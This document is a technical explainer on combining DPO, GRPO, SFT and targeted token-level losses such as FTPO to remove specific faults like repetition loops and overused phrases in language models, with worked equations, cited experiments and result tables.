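# Combining DPO, GRPO and targeted losses to correct specific faults in language models

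## Background: how DPO and GRPO train a model

Developers train most of a language model's behaviour with one general method, usually Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DPO trains the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. GRPO has the model write several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods change behaviour broadly, so a developer who wants to remove one fault from an otherwise good model may add a targeted loss, a training objective meant to correct that fault while changing other behaviour as little as possible.

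Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, the January 2026 announcement of a small reasoning model, describes a typical case. Partway through training, about 15% of the model's responses to a set of representative prompts got stuck repeating a piece of text and never reached a conclusion, which developers call a doom loop. The finished model solves about 88% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The company had to remove the loops while preserving the model's mathematical ability. How far DPO or GRPO can do that alone depends on what each computes.

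### Logits, probabilities and losses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose a model can choose from only three tokens, "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If training lowers the logit of "Wait" to 0, its probability drops to 21%, and the probability of "So" rises to 58% even though its logit hasn't changed. Probability taken from one token always goes to others, which is one reason a correction can have unintended effects.

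The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ is the model, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. A loss is a function that training minimises. After each batch of examples, an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

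### Supervised fine-tuning and preference pairs

After a model has learned to predict text in general, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example responses. The textbook chapter *Post-training* gives the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Minimising the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss raises the probability of each token in the examples, given the tokens before it. The loss treats all examples as equally good and has no term for responses the model should avoid. SFT barely reduced the rate of loops in Liquid AI's model, from 15.74% to 14.98%.

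A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ ($w$ for winner, $l$ for loser). The rejected response supplies the missing negative example. People find it far easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one, and another language model can also do the comparing. For a looping model, the chosen response might reach an answer while the rejected one loops.

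Developers commonly represent such comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

### The DPO loss

The older procedure had two steps. Developers trained a separate reward model on the pairs, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise

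$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model usually taken after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy.

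Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

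$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best model. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. But Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models can compute. For each response, take the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability at the start:

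$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The DPO loss compares this logarithm for the two responses of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets. The logarithm $h(y)$ is positive if the response $y$ has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely.

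At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the logarithm is +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the term inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

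The constant $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move before a pair has little effect on training. A pair's weight falls to 0.05 once $\beta$ times the difference between the two logarithms reaches about 2.9. That takes a difference of 29 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 6 at $\beta = 0.5$. A large $\beta$ therefore keeps the model near its reference. With a small $\beta$, the model can move far enough to over-optimise, as Lambert warns in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training.

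DPO applies a single $\beta$ to every token of every response, which is a problem for a developer who wants to fix one fault. In *Antislop*, a study of overused phrases, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) call $\beta$ "a coarse tool" because high values impair learning and low values let the logits drift far enough to damage the model. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely.

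### GRPO, step by step

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model trains on scores for responses it has just generated. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that requires less memory and compute. PPO needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to estimate the score a response should get. GRPO instead uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt as its estimate.

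1. The model in its current state, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to a prompt $x$. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The Jais Team (2026), in *Jais 3*, a report on six Arabic-centred models, used groups of 16.
2. A scorer gives each response a reward $R_i$. The scorer may be a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it is a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or by running tests on code.
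3. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives each response its advantage:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

4. The optimiser makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit on the size of the change.

If four responses to an arithmetic problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Training pushes up the probability of every token in the two correct responses and pushes down the probability of every token in the two wrong ones, with equal strength before any adjustment for length. If all four responses are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the direction of the update.

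This happens often. In *Jais 3*, the share of groups with identical rewards rose during training from 9–23% to 30–57% in every model but the smallest. For the largest model, 80% of the mathematics groups had identical rewards, and the developers sampled 267 groups on average to get 128 usable ones. Rare faults cause the same problem. If a model looped on one response in a hundred and the loops fell at random across prompts, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain no loop, and a penalty on looping would change nothing in those groups. In practice the loops are not quite random, since hard prompts cause more of them.

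*DeepSeekMath* also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

For the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages become +1 and −1. Some implementations use the sample formula, which divides by $G-1$ and gives slightly smaller advantages. The course documentation of Hugging Face, a platform for open models, uses it to calculate a standard deviation of 0.53 for a group of eight with four correct responses. Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when nearly all responses in a group succeed or nearly all fail. One correct response among 16 has an advantage of 0.94 without the division and 3.9 with it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the trade-off. Dividing gives more weight to prompts with such uneven results.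 A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove that bias, but gives less weight to hard problems that only a few responses solve, which may be the most instructive ones. *Jais 3* follows Dr. GRPO here, and Liquid AI's model also omits the division.

The limit on the size of the change works through a ratio for each token $t$ of response $i$:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

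The ratio is 1 when the update begins and moves away from 1 as the optimiser takes several steps on the same batch. GRPO gives each token a value $u_{i,t}$, averages these values over each response and then over the group, and maximises the result:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t u_{i,t}\Big], \qquad u_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

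where $|y_i|$ is the length of the response in tokens, and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good response stops receiving a push once it is 20% more likely than at the start of the round, and a token in a bad response stops once it is 20% less likely. If a token has moved the wrong way, the push stays on. The clip rarely comes into play in a steady run: in *Jais 3* it was active on fewer than 0.3% of tokens in the models of ordinary dense design.

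The last term is the same penalty for drift from the reference model, with its own $\beta$, which *DeepSeekMath* set to 0.04. Many recent runs leave out this penalty, including *Jais 3* and Liquid AI's basic setup, which had no reference model. Clipping limits how far the model moves in each round, but many small moves can still add up to a large one.

### What each method needs, and what it scores

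DPO needs only a fixed file of pairs, which can come from people, from another model or from the model itself. The model generates no text during training, so the pairs become outdated as it changes. Liquid AI sampled six candidate responses per prompt from its model after SFT. Its pairs were therefore on-policy data, meaning data generated by the model in training, and they contained the loops that the model produced at that point. They could not contain a loop that first appeared halfway through the DPO stage.

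GRPO keeps its data fresh by generating new responses throughout training, which takes a lot of compute. The training run for each *Jais 3* model used 200 rounds of 2,048 responses, or about 410,000 responses of up to 16,384 tokens each. GRPO also needs a scorer that runs automatically on every response. That is easy for repeated text, which a short program can detect, and much harder for sycophancy. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) lists compute-heavy sampling and the careful calibration of rewards as drawbacks of treating loops with reinforcement learning. The company was presenting its own alternative, but the *Jais 3* figures support its point about sampling.

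In their standard forms, both methods score a whole response. If a response reasons soundly for 900 tokens and then starts to loop, GRPO gives all its tokens the same advantage, so the sound reasoning gets the same push downward as the loop. Dividing by $|y_i|$ also spreads that push over the full length, which leaves very little for the one token where the loop began. (*DeepSeekMath* describes a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but it needs a scorer that can grade steps.) DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole rejected response and has much the same problem, unless the chosen and rejected responses open with the same 900 tokens. Those tokens then contribute equally to both sides of the difference and cancel, so DPO trains only on the part after the split. Two responses that the model samples independently will usually diverge long before that. Final Token Preference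 Optimization (FTPO), the targeted loss that Paech and colleagues proposed, always compares alternatives for a single next token after a shared opening.

### Three ways of combining methods

Combinations of this kind became common in 2025, when RLVR had become the main way to train reasoning models. A reward that checks only the final answer does not penalize a correct response for being needlessly long, and *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) cites ten papers from 2025 that tie the reward to length. The argument for FTPO, also from 2025, is that DPO is too imprecise for faults that begin at one token.

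A developer can put several losses into one training run. The optimiser then minimises a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{general}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}}$$

and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the fault counts against everything else. GRPO in its original form already has this structure, with the drift penalty as the added term. Both losses act on the same parameters at every step, so they can pull against each other, and a good value for $\lambda$ usually has to come from trial runs.

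Training in successive stages avoids having to balance the losses against each other. Each loss gets its own run, which starts from the model that the previous run produced. *Jais 3* used SFT, then a short FTPO stage to reduce loops, then RLVR. The next stage can undo the FTPO correction because the FTPO loss is no longer applied, and only measuring the model again can show whether this has happened.

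GRPO can also combine several terms in one reward. For prompts that impose constraints on the answer, *Jais 3* starts from the fraction of constraints that a response satisfies and subtracts weighted penalties for repetition (0.4), excessive brevity (0.3), excessive length (0.1) and the wrong script (0.2). If four responses satisfy every constraint, the constraint check alone gives each a reward of 1 and provides no signal. If one of them also has a repetition score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty lowers its reward to 0.8 and the mean to 0.95, so its advantage is −0.15 and that of the other three is +0.05. If all four responses repeated themselves equally, subtracting the mean would cancel the penalty. A targeted loss term can act on a fault even when every sampled response shares it.

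Liquid AI used both DPO and RLVR to reduce looping in its model. For DPO, if any of the six candidate responses looped, the developers used a looping one as the rejected response. They then added a reward penalty for repeated sequences of words or tokens early in RLVR. The loop rate fell from 14.98% after SFT to 4.32% after DPO and 0.36% after RLVR. Liquid AI doesn't report a run without the penalty or one with ordinary preference pairs, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from these targeted changes rather than from DPO and RLVR themselves.

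## Diagnosing a fault and choosing the lightest remedy

Without comparison runs of that kind, a developer can't know whether a fault needs its own loss. A different sampling setting or better preference pairs may be enough, and both are easier to try. The easiest step is to count how often the fault occurs and find out which prompts and settings produce it before doing any training.

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied loops in Google's open Gemma 4 models. They asked for long factual lists, such as all 88 constellations, and wrote a program to detect loops. The program counts an output as a loop if it ends in the same 5 to 40 tokens repeated at least three times, or if it contains at least four identical lines in a row, ignoring list numbers. When people checked 81 outputs, 88% of those the program had flagged were real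 loops, and it had caught 82% of the real loops. Loop rates varied sharply with the settings. When asked for every episode of *The Wire*, the largest model looped in five of eight responses with its reasoning mode on and in none with it off. Eight responses is a small sample, but the difference suggests that turning reasoning off could reduce loops without any training.

Counting can also help separate causes. After Lazaridis and colleagues edited a few weights to suppress the loops, the two larger models still got stuck in long outputs, repeatedly correcting themselves about facts they seemed unable to recall. Missing knowledge may be the cause, though the experiments don't establish this, and training against repetition can't supply it. In other cases the training data may be at fault. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that several instruction-tuned models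 loop little, while severe looping has returned in reasoning models, whose training examples are full of backtracking.

The general method can also leave a fault in place or create one, and DPO and GRPO do this in different ways.

### How DPO can make good responses less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 12. The gap is then 10, the term inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the chosen response is now only about a seventh as likely as it was. Other responses have gained the probability these two lost, and no term in the loss controls which responses gain it.

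*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It describes the displacement as benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Its simplest experiments trained a model with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. As Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". As OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

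The explanation lies in how a model computes logits. At each position the network produces a list of numbers, the hidden state, and every token $v$ has its own list, $W_v$. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's logit. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the logit of each token changes by an amount proportional to

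$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

In a two-dimensional example, the tokens' output vectors are $(-1, 0.5)$ for "No", $(-2, 0)$ for "Never" and $(1, 0.5)$ for "Yes". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives $(1, 0.5)$. A step in that direction changes the logit of "No" by −0.75, that of "Never" by −2 and that of "Yes" by +1.25. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as the loss requires, but only the logit of "Yes" rises. This happens because "No" and "Never" have so much in common that the subtraction removes most of what made "No" a negative answer.

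For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden states. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden states over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

One experiment trained models on sets of 512 pairs, with scores that differed from set to set. The higher a set's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost, though in low-scoring sets they gained probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

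Their largest experiment resembles the repair of a fault. They wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more often, so they sampled two responses per prompt from the model and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were already refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on these prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Adding an SFT term on the chosen responses prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the SFT term did.

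The risky pairs for repairing a fault are therefore those in which both responses have the fault or neither does. Pairs with loops carry an extra risk because a looping response is usually much longer than a good one, and Razin and colleagues found that pairs with a longer rejected response tend to have high CHES scores. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and they note that DPO's success in general instruction-following suggests displacement is often harmless. A developer can check for displacement with little extra work by logging $h(y_w)$ during training and reading the model's outputs.

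### Vocabulary collapse behind good ranking scores

In more extreme cases, one token gains so much probability that the model writes little else. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 14 of 17 base models from different lineages, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its main loss differs from standard DPO in that it ranks four responses to a prompt by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model. One of the models, Llama-2-7B, learned to rank the best of four responses first on 99.5% of unseen lists, but by then 96% of its outputs had degenerated. Of the probability that training had taken from the model's earlier choices, 89% had moved to a single token, "textt".

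Li and colleagues traced the collapse to a shift in the final hidden states that is nearly the same at every position, in both chosen and rejected responses. In four collapsing runs, this shared shift lowered the log-probabilities of both by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by only 0.2 to 2.7. A loss that depends on the gap therefore does little to limit the shift. Adding the shift to an untrained model made it collapse too, but adding random shifts of the same size did not.

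Standard DPO produced a smaller shift and no collapse, even with three times the usual training. The difference comes from how large the log-probability gap must be before the loss stops widening it. The reference model doesn't account for it, because adding one to the per-token loss didn't prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues put the stopping point where $\beta$ times the gap reaches 5. With their $\beta$ of 0.12, a loss that averages over tokens gets there at a gap of about 42 per token. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and responses averaging 182 tokens, it gets there at only about 0.3 per token. A targeted loss that averages over tokens but keeps a $\beta$ meant for DPO could therefore push the model towards a per-token gap more than a hundred times larger.

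Ranking accuracy would not reveal the damage. In a separate set of 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.78 between a run's ranking accuracy and how often an external reward model scored its outputs higher than the base model's. A developer therefore can't choose between losses by ranking accuracy alone. Because the runs used different losses, the correlation doesn't show that better ranking harms the text within any one recipe.

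Their remedy leaves the shift out when it computes the scores of rejected responses, and adds one or both of these penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{norm}} \lVert \bar b \rVert + \lambda_{\text{loud}}\, \kappa \log \sum_v e^{(W\bar b)_v/\kappa}$$

Here $\bar b$ is the average shift, $W\bar b$ is its effect on the logits, and $\kappa$ is a constant that controls how strongly the largest effects dominate the sum. The first penalty makes the shift smaller, and the second stops it from favouring a few tokens. In four base models, with up to three times the usual training, no single token received more than 20% of the released probability, and ranking accuracy stayed between 94% and 96%.

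The full remedy's advantage over simpler protection is less clear. Training Llama-2 with only an SFT term on the best response still moved 71% of the released probability to one rare token. But only 2% of the model's outputs degenerated, compared with 6–12% under the full remedy, and the external judge rated the two methods about equally on UltraFeedback. A developer worried about collapse could reasonably start with the SFT term and watch for a token whose logit rises everywhere.

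### How often GRPO samples a rare fault

GRPO learns about a fault only from groups in which some responses have it and others don't. If a fault occurs in a share $p$ of responses, independently of the prompt, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains it at least once is

$$1 - (1-p)^G$$

| Fault rate | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |

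A very common fault is just as hard to learn from. If 99% of responses flatter the user, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a response that doesn't.

A rare fault still appears many times in a large run. Each *Jais 3* model generated 410,000 responses, so a fault with a 1% rate would appear about 4,100 times. But every informative group would train the model on the general reward, while only a few would train it on the fault.

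The fault may also be concentrated in a few prompts, which the average rate doesn't show. If a tenth of the prompts cause loops in 10% of responses and the rest never do, the overall rate is still 1%, but 81% of the groups for those difficult prompts contain a loop. Finding such prompts and sampling them more often makes GRPO more useful against the fault without changing its loss. Alternatively, the developer can sample many responses once, keep the faulty ones and use them in preference pairs. At a fault rate of 1%, 100,000 responses yield about 1,000 examples, which DPO can use in every pass through the data.

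### SFT and DPO on the same two faults

Few studies compare different methods of training one model against the same fault. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT, DPO and SFT followed by DPO on repetition and sycophancy, starting from Llama-3.1-8B each time. One set of runs trained the model to increase the behaviour, and another trained it to reduce it. The SFT runs to reduce repetition, for example, used responses that a larger model had rewritten without the repetition.

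In the results table, the repetition rate is the share of three-character sequences in a text that repeat earlier ones, and the sycophancy score measures the model's preference for sycophantic answers.

| Training | Repetition, trained to increase | Repetition, trained to reduce | Sycophancy, trained to increase | Sycophancy, trained to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
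| DPO | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

SFT moved both behaviours a long way in the intended direction. DPO alone barely moved them, and the model trained to repeat itself less ended up repeating itself slightly more than the one trained to repeat itself more. Wang and colleagues also compared the internal activity associated with each behaviour before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the average was 0.94 for DPO and 0.75 for SFT. They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a model's internal representation of a behaviour, whereas preference training mostly changes how strongly the model uses the existing one.

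Their training runs support only a narrower conclusion, that a short DPO stage with a low learning rate may leave a fault almost unchanged. DPO ran for 60 steps with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, while SFT ran for 100 to 600 steps with a learning rate 20 times as high. In the repetition experiment, DPO used only 7,680 of about 756,000 pairs. Any method would change a model less under those conditions.

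In the run that used SFT and then DPO to reduce repetition, the DPO stage lowered the average probability that the model gave to repetitive test responses from 0.92 to 0.60, but the measured repetition rate rose from 0.37 to 0.56. A model can become less likely to produce the particular bad responses in a test set and still show more of the fault, so the developer has to count the fault in newly generated text.

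### Changing how the model picks tokens

A developer can often reduce repetition without training, by changing how the model picks each token from its probabilities. A repetition penalty, for example, lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. This takes minutes to test and is easy to undo. Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.15 or more (1.0 means no penalty) reduced loops in several cases in the Gemma 4 models.

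The repetition penalty can't distinguish a loop from legitimate repetition. At a setting of 1.30 on one of the smaller Gemma models, 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. The program needed the command `writeln!` many times, but the penalty applied to it after its first use, and the model switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist. The penalty also damaged ordinary sentences, changing "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". The code was unaffected at 1.15, and the largest model's code was unaffected even at 1.30.

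A more selective penalty, DRY, applies only to tokens that would continue a sequence already in the text. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) tested DRY on eight models and found that it cut the share of very long outputs that looped from 95–100% to 27–38%. Judged quality changed by at most 0.2 points. The text became more varied but no better, so a lower loop rate alone is weak evidence that a remedy has worked.

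Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, also has limits. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that higher temperatures make loops less frequent, but that loops of numbers persist even at 1.0 and reasoning often becomes less accurate.

Extra randomness cannot break some loops. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability such as 95%, and discards the rest. Once the next token of a loop has a probability of 96%, it is the only one left, so the chance of escape is zero. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) analyses this condition and finds that DRY, whose penalty is capped, can also leave some loops locked.

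These remedies require control of the sampler, which developers give up when they release a model openly. They also work only on faults that appear as patterns in the tokens. A sampler cannot detect sycophancy, and a length limit cuts off a long answer without making it more concise.

### New pairs under ordinary DPO

A service can also detect a looping response and run the request again, but the tokens from the looping response are still wasted. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) estimated that replacing looping requests with ones of average length would cut total processing time by over 42% in some scenarios. They chose to train looping out of their models, which transcribe scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese, using the standard DPO loss and pairs selected for the purpose.

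Cardoso and colleagues had four models already trained with SFT transcribe 23,726 pages. With the reference transcription, each page had five candidates and ten possible pairs. A large model scored every candidate for completeness, accuracy and format. Of the 237,260 possible pairs, the researchers kept 49,170, with a looping transcription as the rejected response wherever possible. They then trained five models with DPO and tested them on 496 new pages. The table converts the models' loop rates into numbers of pages. Quality measures agreement with the correct text on a scale from 0 to 1.

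| Model | Looping pages after SFT | Looping pages after DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 2 or 3 | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| gemma-3-4b | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |

Loops became less frequent in all five models, by 59% on average, and quality fell noticeably in only one. For three of the models, the change is only a handful of pages, and Cardoso and colleagues give two different rates for olmOCR after DPO, 0.40% and 0.60%. The drop from 80 pages to 20 is much less likely to be due to chance. As with Liquid AI's model, no comparison run used ordinary pairs, so part of the improvement may come from DPO on good transcriptions in general. The pairs also pooled the outputs of four models, so each model trained largely on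 the failures of others.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B also show that a general method can cause a fault. Before this training, the model looped on 3 of the 496 pages. SFT raised its quality from 0.549 to 0.819 but also made it loop on 16 pages, and DPO removed only some of the new loops. Had Cardoso and colleagues measured only the finished model, they might have blamed the loops on the original model.

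### When to write a new loss

The order in which to try remedies depends mainly on how much work and risk each one adds. A sampler change comes first because it leaves the model unchanged. New preference pairs come next because the DPO loss is familiar and already has tools. A new loss comes after these because it has its own settings to tune and its own ways of going wrong, as the per-token loss in *ECHO* did.

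Before trying a new loss, a developer should test ordinary DPO properly. The test needs two training runs, one on pairs that target the fault and one on the same number of ordinary pairs. The targeted pairs should be generated from the current model, with a clear difference between the two responses, and training should last long enough to change the model's behaviour. If the fault is at least as common in newly generated text after the targeted run as after the other, the targeted pairs have added nothing. If DPO has also made the rejected responses in a held-out set much less likely, as it did in the repetition runs of Wang and colleagues, then the model has learned the pairs. In that case, more pairs of the same kind will probably not help, and a different loss is justified.

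The choice of loss depends on the details of the failure. If the fault begins at one token and DPO also changes the text around it, a loss that acts on a single token, such as FTPO, is a natural candidate. If the fault becomes rarer but the chosen responses lose probability or quality falls, the developer can first raise $\beta$ or remove pairs that are too similar, and then add a term that protects good responses. These steps would be reasonable for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose looping pages fell from 16 to 7 while its quality dropped by 0.026. If nearly every response in a GRPO group has the fault, a separate loss term is a better choice than a penalty in the reward.

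The results for Nanonets-OCR2-3B don't justify adding a new loss. After DPO, the model looped on one of 496 pages, which is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 1%. A test of that size couldn't show whether a new loss had reduced looping, so the next step would be a larger test.

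## Correcting single tokens: loops and overused phrases

When a model overuses a phrase or falls into a loop, the fault usually starts at a single token, either the first token of the phrase or the point where the model begins to copy an earlier sentence. FTPO trains the model on that choice of token, making the offending token less likely and several alternatives more likely, and penalises changes to the rest of the vocabulary.

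Before FTPO, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty for unwanted continuations, such as repeated phrases, to the ordinary training loss. If the model gives an unwanted token a probability of $p$, the penalty is $-\log(1-p)$, which is about 0.1 at a probability of 10% and 2.3 at 90%. Unlike this penalty, FTPO has one term that determines which plausible alternatives should gain the lost probability and another that limits how far other logits may move.

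### One rejected token and several alternatives

An FTPO training example consists of a context $x$, one rejected token $r$ and a set $C$ of chosen tokens. In an example from Paech and colleagues, the context is a request for a story followed by the opening "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected token is "Elara", a name that language models overuse, and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". The example ends at the name, so the rest of the story doesn't influence training. Training with only one chosen name might replace one overused name with another.

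Paech and colleagues collect these examples with a sampler that backtracks. The model writes normally until a banned phrase appears. The sampler then returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and samples again. That first token becomes $r$. The chosen tokens are the other candidates at that position whose probability is high enough relative to the most likely candidate's. All the tokens therefore come from the model's own predictions, and the alternatives usually fit the sentence.

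The sampler also works without training. It removed every banned phrase in tests, but repeated backtracking cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Training the model to avoid the phrases removes this slowdown.

### The FTPO loss

Let $z_v$ be the logit of token $v$ at the end of the context, and let $z_v^{\text{ref}}$ be its logit in the frozen reference model. For each chosen token $c$, the lead over the rejected token is $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$. The preference term pushes this lead up to a margin $m$. In the form that *Jais 3* uses, it is

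$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\big(1 + e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\big), \qquad w_c = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the chosen token is no more likely than the rejected one. It shrinks as the chosen token becomes relatively more likely, and reaches 0 at the margin. With a margin of 2, the preference term stops pushing the chosen token once it is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the rejected one.

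Two anchor terms limit the side effects. Let $T$ contain the rejected and chosen tokens, which are the targets of the training, and let $N$ contain the rest of the vocabulary:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{\lambda_N}{|N|}\sum_{v \in N}\big(z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda_T}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T}\max\big(|z_v - z_v^{\text{ref}}| - \tau,\,0\big)^2$$

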